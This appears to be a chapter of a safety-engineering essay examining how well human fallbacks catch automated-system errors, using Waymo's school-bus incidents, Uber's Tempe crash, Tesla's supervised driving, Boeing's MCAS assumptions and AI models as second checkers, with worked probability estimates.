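One of the January violations involved a human decision. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a westbound school bus was stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January to pick up students. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus's red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider, and an empty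 Waymo was coming the other way.

1. The Waymo stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance service: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

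Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. Shepardson writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's query, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The NTSB also has not said why the agent answered incorrectly. The agent may have had a poor view, or may have seen the strobing lights between flashes. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Waymo has since worked with the district to test how the buses' lights behave.

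Whatever the reason, the car was already doing the right thing when it called for help. A "yes" would have kept it where it was. Only a "no" could change anything, and with children boarding, any change was for the worse. For a car that stops at an active bus, asks, and follows the answer, the risk is

P(car passes the bus) = P(agent answers "no" | the signals are active)

The car's own caution has dropped out of the formula. If the car could also refuse the advice, the risk would be

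P(car passes the bus) = P(agent answers "no" | the signals are active) × P(car accepts the "no" | the signals are active and the agent answers "no")

which is never higher and could be far lower.

Waymo says its cars work in the second way. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the car always remains in charge and that an agent's guidance is "just one additional input", according to The Blaze. Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies that run automated vehicles, and all seven claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case casts doubt on this, as Markey's report concludes, and the problem isn't limited to that case. A car can reject bad advice only if it has independent grounds for doing so. It requests help with a bus's signals when its software can't tell whether they are active, so it has little basis for rejecting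 a confident "no".

NHTSA had raised the issue with Waymo before the incident. In the first question of its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked what part remote assistance plays at stopped school buses and what criteria the car or the agent uses to decide that the car may proceed.

A better design would treat the two answers differently, because a wrong "no" sends a car past children, while a wrong "yes" only delays it by a minute or two. Waymo could accept "yes" from one agent but require a second agent to confirm "no", or have the car wait until the bus moves off. Both agents would see the same camera images, so their errors would not be independent, but the second would still catch some wrong answers.

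### What "human in the loop" can mean

Companies often offer a "human in the loop" as a safeguard, but the phrase covers arrangements that work quite differently.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Machine errors the person can catch | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | Watches the road from the driver's seat, ready to take over | Any that the person notices in time | The car carries on |
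| Prior approval | Confirms every action of a certain kind before the machine takes it | Any wrong action of that kind | The action does not happen |
| Advice on request | Answers a question when the car sends one | Only those that the software registers as doubtful | The car waits or works it out alone |
| Remote driving | Moves the car from a distance | Mainly those that have left the car stuck | The car stays where it is |
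| Later review | Studies recordings and gets the software changed | Any that leaves a record, but only for next time | The fault stays |

Waymo's remote assistance agents give advice on request. They do not watch the cars continuously, so they avoid the loss of attention that comes with long monitoring. They also do not steer the cars. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a car remotely, and only when the car is stopped. Austin's review of its bus videos belongs in the last row, although an outsider carried it out.

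The main weakness of advice on request is that the software determines when to request it. In Waymo's account to NHTSA of the August fault, the software determined that the car was in the way and drove on. The account mentions no request for help, and without one a remote agent could not have corrected the decision.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet meets 10,000 school buses with active signals. The cars drive past ten of them without asking the remote agents. At another 500 they stop and ask, and the agents wrongly answer "no" 1% of the time. The agents have then prevented none of the ten violations and added five. They do help the company keep its cars moving, because a car that has stopped for a parked bus with its lights off might otherwise stand there all morning. Remote advice can also make a car safer, for example when it has stopped somewhere dangerous and needs to move,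 but at a school bus the car is nearly always safest standing still.

### One driver in three thousand cars

People commit the great majority of these offences. School Transportation News reports that the Austin district had 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and now has a little over 7,000. The registered owner, which for a robotaxi is Waymo LLC, gets a $300 ticket by post. Most people seem to stop after one ticket. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, puts the share who offend again at only 2%.

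Koopman argues that states have treated Waymo too leniently. A person who passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably lose their licence, but Waymo's software kept driving with no visible penalty from any state regulator. He suggests something like the points system for human drivers, so that repeated dangerous behaviour would force a company to stop operating, at least in the conditions where the problem occurs.

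The comparison with a single bad driver is not quite fair, because the software meets far more buses than any person does. Suppose a careful driver wrongly passes one in every thousand active buses. Someone who meets a hundred a year will offend about once a decade, while an equally careful fleet that meets 20,000 will offend 20 times a year. A rule based on offences per licence would ban this fleet for its size, so a fair test of how well the software drives has to count offences per bus encountered.

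Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can do that calculation properly, but Austin's figures give a rough idea. At the usual pace, all drivers together would have committed about 3,500 violations by mid-January, about halfway through the school year. Waymo's 24 are roughly one in 150 of those, so its software did better than people only if Waymos made up more than one in 150 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Koopman estimates that it did perhaps ten times worse, which would fit a share of about one vehicle in 1,500, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers even before the fixes. Checking either claim requires knowing how often Waymo's cars meet stopped buses, and NHTSA asked for that number for each vehicle in its December letter.

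Even if Waymo's cars and human drivers had equal violation rates per bus, the fleet would need different treatment, because a software update changes every car while a ticket changes one person's behaviour. Waymo updated more than 3,000 vehicles in twelve days, while the district's cameras took more than a year to reduce violations by about a third. A bad update can spread just as quickly. The August release gave the whole fleet a new fault within weeks, and there had been no sign of it in more than 100 million miles driven on earlier releases.

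Waymo could also foresee its next violations in a way that a crowd of human drivers could not. After the first dozen videos, it could expect more the following week, in the same city and at the same times of day. By continuing to operate, it chose to accept them while it worked on a fix. Stopping for eight hours a day would have carried a risk too, since some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often. But Waymo could have kept most of the service running by putting safety drivers in the cars, or by using the online services that track school buses to route around them. Koopman mentions both options and knows of no sign that Waymo tried either.

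Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses. Waymo recalled the software anyway, which was the right way to use the comparison. The human error rate may help show how urgent a fault is, but it does not excuse leaving a known fault in every car.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. At some junctions they also sent requests to remote agents to confirm what they had detected. By Waymo's account, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Some cars stood in the road waiting for an answer and made the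 congestion worse. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one agent for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on a normal day, because Waymo says that exchanges typically last only seconds and that its cars resolve most requests before a human responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*.

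A power cut is different because it affects every car in the area at once. Suppose, as an invented bad case, that all 70 agents worldwide are serving one city and each request takes half a minute, so they can answer at most 140 requests a minute. If a thousand cars each reach a junction with no working lights after every three minutes of driving, and ask for help each time, each car gets an answer only about once every seven minutes and spends more than half its time standing at junctions. An average staffing ratio is a poor guide because the agents are a shared fallback, and they can serve 43 cars each only while the cars get into difficulty at different times. A power cut is a common-cause failure, since it disables the traffic lights and uses up the agents' spare capacity at the same time.

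The delay also changes what counts as a safe response. One car that stops and waits for help is a nuisance, but many cars doing so on the same evening can block streets that fire engines and ambulances need, even if each car acted cautiously.

More staff would shorten the queue, but Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of questions its cars ask. After the power cut, it said it would give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it was revising confirmation checks that dated from an early, more cautious stage of deployment. That is reasonable for a dark junction, where the car can detect cross traffic and apply a known rule. At a school bus, fewer questions would mean fewer wrong answers from agents, but also more decisions by software that had already driven past stopped buses without consulting an agent. On 12 January,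 not asking would have prevented the violation only if the car had stayed put on its own.

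## Drivers and pilots asked to catch the machine's errors

Waymo's remote agents receive a question when a car's software is uncertain, but someone supervising from the driver's seat often gets no prompt and must notice an error within a few seconds, possibly after hours without one. Companies have still relied on such supervisors to make unfinished driving software safe enough for public roads. The best-documented failure of this kind of supervision happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, when a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

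### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's sensors and software, which did all the driving on mapped routes. The operator, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel. She had been told to watch the road, keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls and take over in an emergency. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's official investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

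| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, assumed to be static | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
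| 2.6 | Classified as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; one-second delay before any braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering disengages the software | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

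The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software predicted her movement poorly. It based its predictions on an object's recent positions and a goal that depended on the object's class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore had more than four seconds of data on a person walking steadily towards the car's lane but never combined them into a path. It also had no goal for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

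Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, the software held off for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car made no sound to alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

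The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was about 73 feet from the woman. At 43 mph, it could have stopped in about 68 feet if its brakes had reached their full 0.92 g instantly. Brakes take a moment to build force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at perhaps half the speed or less.

The operator was the fallback, and the NTSB found that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the centre console. Her longest such glance lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of road. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start braking. The operator could respond quickly when prompted. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took manual control three seconds after an alert that the software was disengaging.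 In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had removed other safeguards. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, assuming ideal sensors and varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

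After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its class changed, removed the braking delay and put a second operator back in the car. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own account of a crash it had already studied, but the new software does remove the specific fault. The fault was systematic, and the rest of Uber's XC90 fleet had been running the same software.

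### Blaming the nearest person

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's thin oversight of testing. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

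The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which helps protect the technology and its maker. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against explaining accidents by human error. They argue that accidents arise from combinations of causes, including incentives and organisation, and that analysts should generally assume operators made the best judgements they could with the information they had.

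Tempe is an awkward example for that assumption, since watching television at the wheel broke Uber's rules and the operator surely knew it was risky. But her conduct does not excuse a design that depended on no operator ever doing this. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times. Uber should have expected some operators to stop watching the road after so much uneventful driving, and it had recordings that could show which ones did.

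### Rare failures and slow takeovers

Norman Mackworth measured the decline in attention because wartime radar operators had been missing signals. In his experiments, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 74% in the second, and their detection rate did not recover after that.

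A machine's good record also gives the people supervising it a reason to look elsewhere. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do a simulated flying task while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. Participants caught about 82% of the missed faults when the system's reliability varied during the session, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. The NTSB cites this and related research in its Tempe report, and concludes that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

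This means that better software can make the pair less safe. The rate of errors that get past both is

uncaught errors per hour = software errors per hour × (1 − P(person catches the error))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes an error every 10 hours and the driver catches 90% of these errors, so one gets through every 100 hours. An update then halves the software's errors, but the driver relaxes and catches only 70%, so one gets through about every 67 hours. A large enough improvement in the software would outweigh the driver's inattention, so the danger is greatest when the software is good enough for drivers to trust but still needs supervision.

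A driver who notices an error still needs time to take back control. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found that they took about 2.7 seconds on average. At 65 mph, a car covers roughly 257 feet in that time. The averages for individual conditions ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds after a request, and generally longer if they had been reading. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers who had taken back control needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

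Most of these experiments included a clear request to take over, and participants knew they were in a study. The measured times therefore leave out the step that failed in Tempe, where the operator had to notice the problem herself. The times are also averages, but a safety claim depends on the slowest drivers.

### Tesla's supervised cars

Uber paid and trained its operators to supervise, but Tesla gives a similar job to its customers. Its Autopilot controls speed and lane position, while Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles turns, traffic lights and city streets. Drivers using either system must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment.

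Even Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, found it hard to keep watch over Autopilot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from McNeill, who got so comfortable while testing the system in 2016 that he missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The paper describes this kind of automation bias as an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine has raised no alarm. Following a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission. NHTSA later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver played an apparent role. It judged that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them software with more prominent alerts and a lockout for repeat offenders. Four months later,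 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked.

Calling a driver's predictable inattention "foreseeable misuse" makes it partly the manufacturer's responsibility. A federal jury in Miami took a similar view in the Benavides case. On 25 April 2019, the driver of a Model S with Autopilot on bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

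In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver responsible for the rest. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, puts the award at about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that awards of this size deter useful innovation. The driver's carelessness was hardly in doubt, but it was not the only issue in the case, and the jury could divide responsibility between the driver and Tesla, which a finding of a single "probable cause" does not allow.

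NHTSA is now investigating a different weakness in FSD, that the driver may get no sign that anything is wrong. FSD relies on cameras alone, and glare, fog or dust can obscure their view, so Tesla added software meant to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that a later update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine.

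In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall. It covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that the agency was also examining six more crashes that might be related. According to the opening document, NHTSA (2026), the question is whether FSD can detect its own degraded state and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

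NHTSA is now asking for the numbers needed to answer that question. Its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), requests the time from when a view becomes obscured to when the system recognises it, and from then to the alert and the disengagement. The letter also notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they needed to step in. If so, telling customers to pay attention would not have been enough, since a driver can watch the road closely and still not know what the cameras have missed.

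A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns FSD running red lights and entering the wrong lane. It covered 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

Tesla responds to such cases by citing its overall record. In November 2025 it said that cars using FSD went about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with roughly 700,000 for the average American driver. If the comparison were fair, supervised FSD would be about seven times as safe. But unlike Waymo's figures, Tesla's measure the combined performance of the software and a human driver. The software could be excellent, or it could be mediocre with alert owners correcting its mistakes. In the second case, safety could decline as owners grew used to the system and watched it less closely.

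The comparison has other weaknesses. Teslas are newer than the average American car, and drivers choose when to turn FSD on, so they may drive the hardest miles themselves. Tesla counts a crash against the system if it was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's letter uses 15 seconds. The longer window catches cases in which the software created a dangerous situation and the driver failed to get out of it. NHTSA has also asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, including manual. That would allow a better comparison between Teslas with and without FSD, especially if Tesla also broke the mileage down by type of road. The crash counts may need correcting as well, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA thinks some went unreported.

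Recent fatal crashes don't settle the matter. In June 2026 NHTSA began investigating a Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that driver assistance was on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another death in which Tesla's data showed the system was engaged. Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in federal records that November (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). "Engaged" means only that the system was on, and redactions in the records make it hard for outsiders to learn what the software or the driver did.

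### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Airline pilots have far more training than Tesla owners, but they too have failed to respond as a manufacturer expected. This happened in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which involved no AI. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS that moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. As first delivered, MCAS acted on a single sensor, so one false reading could trigger it.

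Boeing considered that possibility and classed it as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The class determines how reliable the equipment has to be. By convention, a major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. The lower class depended heavily on pilots bringing the aircraft back under control. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed, in line with federal guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

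Pilots were usually allowed four seconds for this response. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator years earlier and had judged the outcome catastrophic. For the formal assessment, Boeing tested pilots' responses to the stabiliser movement in a simulator without the other effects of a failed sensor.

The real crews faced all of these problems at once. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, one angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed. Then MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots countered it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but it could start again five seconds after they stopped. It did so more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft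 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. After several activations they switched off the electric trim, turned it back on, and switched it off for good when the problem returned. Pilots could catch the error, but the two crews' different responses show that a safety analysis must estimate how often trained pilots will catch it, not just whether they can.

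By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off in March 2019, pilots worldwide had instructions to use the cutout switches. The crew apparently did so, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. They appear from the flight data to have later restored electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died. The NTSB's chairman, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

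The FAA, the American aviation regulator, let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with changes to the aircraft and the pilots' task. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each steep-angle event, and pilots can always override it by pulling on the column. Most of the improvement comes from relying less on pilots to correct MCAS's errors. Pilots also have revised procedures and must train in a simulator.

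The NTSB had asked for wider changes, with manufacturers using validated methods to test their assumptions about pilots against every alert a failure could trigger. A law passed in December 2020 addressed part of the problem by requiring newly certified airliners to have alerting systems that help crews decide what to deal with first. The law set a two-year deadline for aircraft already awaiting approval, but Congress later exempted two MAX versions in exchange for specific safety upgrades.

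### Measuring the human fallback

A claim that a human will catch the error is a claim about a probability:

P(caught) = P(notices) × P(acts correctly, having noticed) × P(acts in time, having acted correctly)

If the success rate is 90% at each of the three stages, the overall rate is only 73%, so more than one error in four gets through. Anyone relying on a human fallback should be able to state these rates for the people who will do the job.

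The time available to correct an error runs from when the person could first detect it to the last moment at which a correct action still works. Designers should compare this time with the slowest responses they expect, not the mean. They also need to measure how many people notice the cue among everything else on the road or in the cockpit, since a warning that works alone in a simulator may fail alongside others. Practice has to include the rare failure, because a driver or pilot who mostly supervises gets little chance to rehearse it. The person also needs working controls and a machine that does not undo the correction. Tesla's Cybercab, which began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), so its safety case cannot rely on a driver.

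Testing whether supervisors catch the machine's errors requires staging some. To show with 95% confidence that supervisors catch at least 95% of errors, a company would need them to catch about 59 in a row, spread across different people. Showing a catch rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take about 299. The errors also have to be unannounced and about as rare as in real use, which makes the test slow and expensive. A session with a fault every few minutes would be much cheaper, but it would measure how well people catch faults when they are expecting them.

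## An AI as second checker of human work

People are poor supervisors of reliable machines, so some researchers suggest having an AI check people's work instead. A chemist might show a language model the plan for an experiment, or a radiologist might have software mark suspicious spots on a mammogram. In both cases the AI only advises and a person decides, so neither is a control loop. But laboratories and clinics are good places to measure what a second check adds, because researchers can plant known hazards in a test or follow patients to find missed cancers.

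### A dispute about laboratory hazards

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models recognise the dangers of laboratory work, using multiple-choice questions and realistic scenarios in which a model has to name the hazards itself. None of the 19 models, all from late 2024 or earlier, scored above 70% at naming hazards, and the researchers judged them too unreliable to use safely in laboratories.

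Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objected that this treats the model as if it worked alone. Suppose a researcher notices 80% of hazards and a model notices 70%. If the two miss things independently, a hazard gets past both with probability

P(both miss) = 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

Adding the model cuts missed hazards from 20% to 6%. Even a model that notices only 60% of hazards would cut them to 8%. If a tired researcher on a night shift notices half the hazards, a model that notices 70% would cut missed hazards from 50% to 15%.

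The two sides are partly arguing about different jobs for the model. Zhou and colleagues worried about models that design or run experiments, where a model's error creates a danger that somebody else has to catch. Radpour has the person do the work and the model only add warnings. A 70% detector could easily be useful for adding warnings even if it is unfit to design or run experiments. Today's models would probably score higher than those of 2024, but the argument applies to any imperfect checker.

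The model's usefulness as a checker depends on arithmetic that rests on some generous assumptions. One is the human score of 80%, which Radpour chose as an illustration. The nearest measured figure comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that people averaged 65.5% on a sample of the multiple-choice questions when answering without reference material. That was a different task, but a lower human score would strengthen Radpour's case, since a person who misses more has more to gain from a second check. The other assumptions are that the errors are independent, that the person works as carefully with the model as without it, and that the person acts on every correct warning. Radpour acknowledges that these can fail and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case.

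Radpour's clinical evidence shows a smaller benefit than the arithmetic example. In one study, AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a cut of 45%, whereas the 70% detector in the example cuts errors by 70%.

### When both miss the same thing

Call the person's miss rate p and the model's q. If their misses have a correlation of r, then

P(both miss) = pq + r·√(p(1−p)·q(1−q))

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the square root is about 0.183, so each tenth of correlation adds nearly two percentage points.

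| Correlation r | Hazards that both miss | Share of the person's misses that the model catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 6% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 24% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 0% |

At r = 0.5 the pair still does better than the person alone, but the gain is almost two thirds smaller than at r = 0. At about 0.76, the highest value possible with these miss rates, the model catches nothing the person missed, although its benchmark score is 70%, as in every other row.

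Correlation doesn't require the two checkers to communicate or copy each other. It is enough that some hazards are harder to see than others. Suppose two people each miss 5% of ordinary hazards and 80% of subtle ones, and one hazard in five is subtle. Each misses 20% overall. If they work entirely separately, independence would suggest that both miss 4%, but the true figure is 13%, nearly all of it subtle hazards. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee put this in general form in 1985, for separately written programs. If θ is the chance that a checker fails on a particular case, then for two checkers of the same kind

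P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than independence predicts. Nuclear analysts make a similar correction when one person checks another's work.

Breast screening shows how strongly two checkers' misses can be correlated. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a Danish cohort with over 250,000 mammograms, in which the first radiologist alone found 63.7% of cancers and two radiologists, with arbitration when they disagreed, found 73.9%. If the second radiologist was as good as the first and their misses were independent, both would have missed only 13% of cancers. In fact 26% were missed, and that is the rate that matters to a person who relies on the second check, whatever the reason for it. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the two radiologists' misses.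 This is probably an overestimate, because an arbitrator sometimes overrules a reader who was right. The count also includes cancers diagnosed up to two years later, some of which no reader could have seen on the original image.

Radpour would answer that a person and a model are different kinds of checker. A model doesn't get tired or stop noticing a shortcut that everyone in the laboratory takes. If the model is strongest where people are weakest, r could be close to zero or even negative, in which case the pair would do better than independence predicts. This is the best reason to prefer an AI checker to a second human one. But somebody has to measure r for each task, because a person and a model may both be unfamiliar with a hazard that appears in few textbooks.

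### When the person leans on the model

People may also look less carefully once they have help. It is easiest to see what this costs by writing the joint miss rate in another way:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(person misses | model misses)

This holds with or without correlation. The model in the example misses 30% of hazards, so the pair does worse than the person did alone if the person catches fewer than a third of the hazards the model misses.

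If the errors are independent, the person's own detection rate would have to fall from 80% to below about 33% before the model did net harm. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a fall to 69% is enough, because the hazards that the model misses are mostly ones the person also finds hard to detect.

A person can also dismiss a correct warning. In the independent case, the person misses 20 of every 100 hazards and the model flags 14 of those. If the person dismisses half of these 14 warnings, the pair misses 13% of hazards instead of 6%. Radpour describes false alarms as friction and missed hazards as catastrophe, which is fair for a single warning. But over months of work, false alarms give people a reason to stop reading the warnings. If one step in a hundred is hazardous and the model wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, only about one warning in eight will be correct.

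American hospitals have had a tool with roughly that record. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone outside the company evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians, who saw the alerts one patient at a time, had no way to notice these error rates.

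### Three models and a vote

If one model isn't reliable enough, an obvious response is to run three and go with the majority. A majority misses a hazard when all three miss it, which has probability p³, or when exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1−p). Together these give

P(majority misses) = 3p² − 2p³

provided the models fail independently. For models that each miss 1% of hazards, the vote cuts misses to 0.03%. For models that each miss 30%, it cuts them only to 21.6%, and if each misses more than half, voting makes things worse. A rule that any single warning counts would cut the 30% to 2.7%, but it multiplies false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5% of safe steps, the three together flag 14% under this rule and 0.7% under majority voting.

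Using three copies of one frozen model leaves the miss rate at 30%, because all three miss the same hazards. Asking a language model several times can filter out occasional errors, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

When models are neither fully independent nor identical, the misses they share soon account for most of the vote's failures as the overlap grows. If three models each miss 1% of hazards, and a tenth of those misses are common to all three, the vote fails about 0.12% of the time, four times the rate for independent models. Adding more models can't bring the rate below 0.1% if they all miss those same hazards. A computer science lecture at the University of Washington describes the benefit of such redundancy as additive, not multiplicative.

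Software engineers hoped for a multiplicative gain in reliability from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a voter compares the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They used the same specification but worked separately, and the experimenters then ran every version on a million test inputs.

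Most versions were very reliable, and some never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as often as expected if the versions failed independently, and eight failed at once on two inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* and found that some programmers had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. They doubted that small changes in how the teams worked would have helped much.

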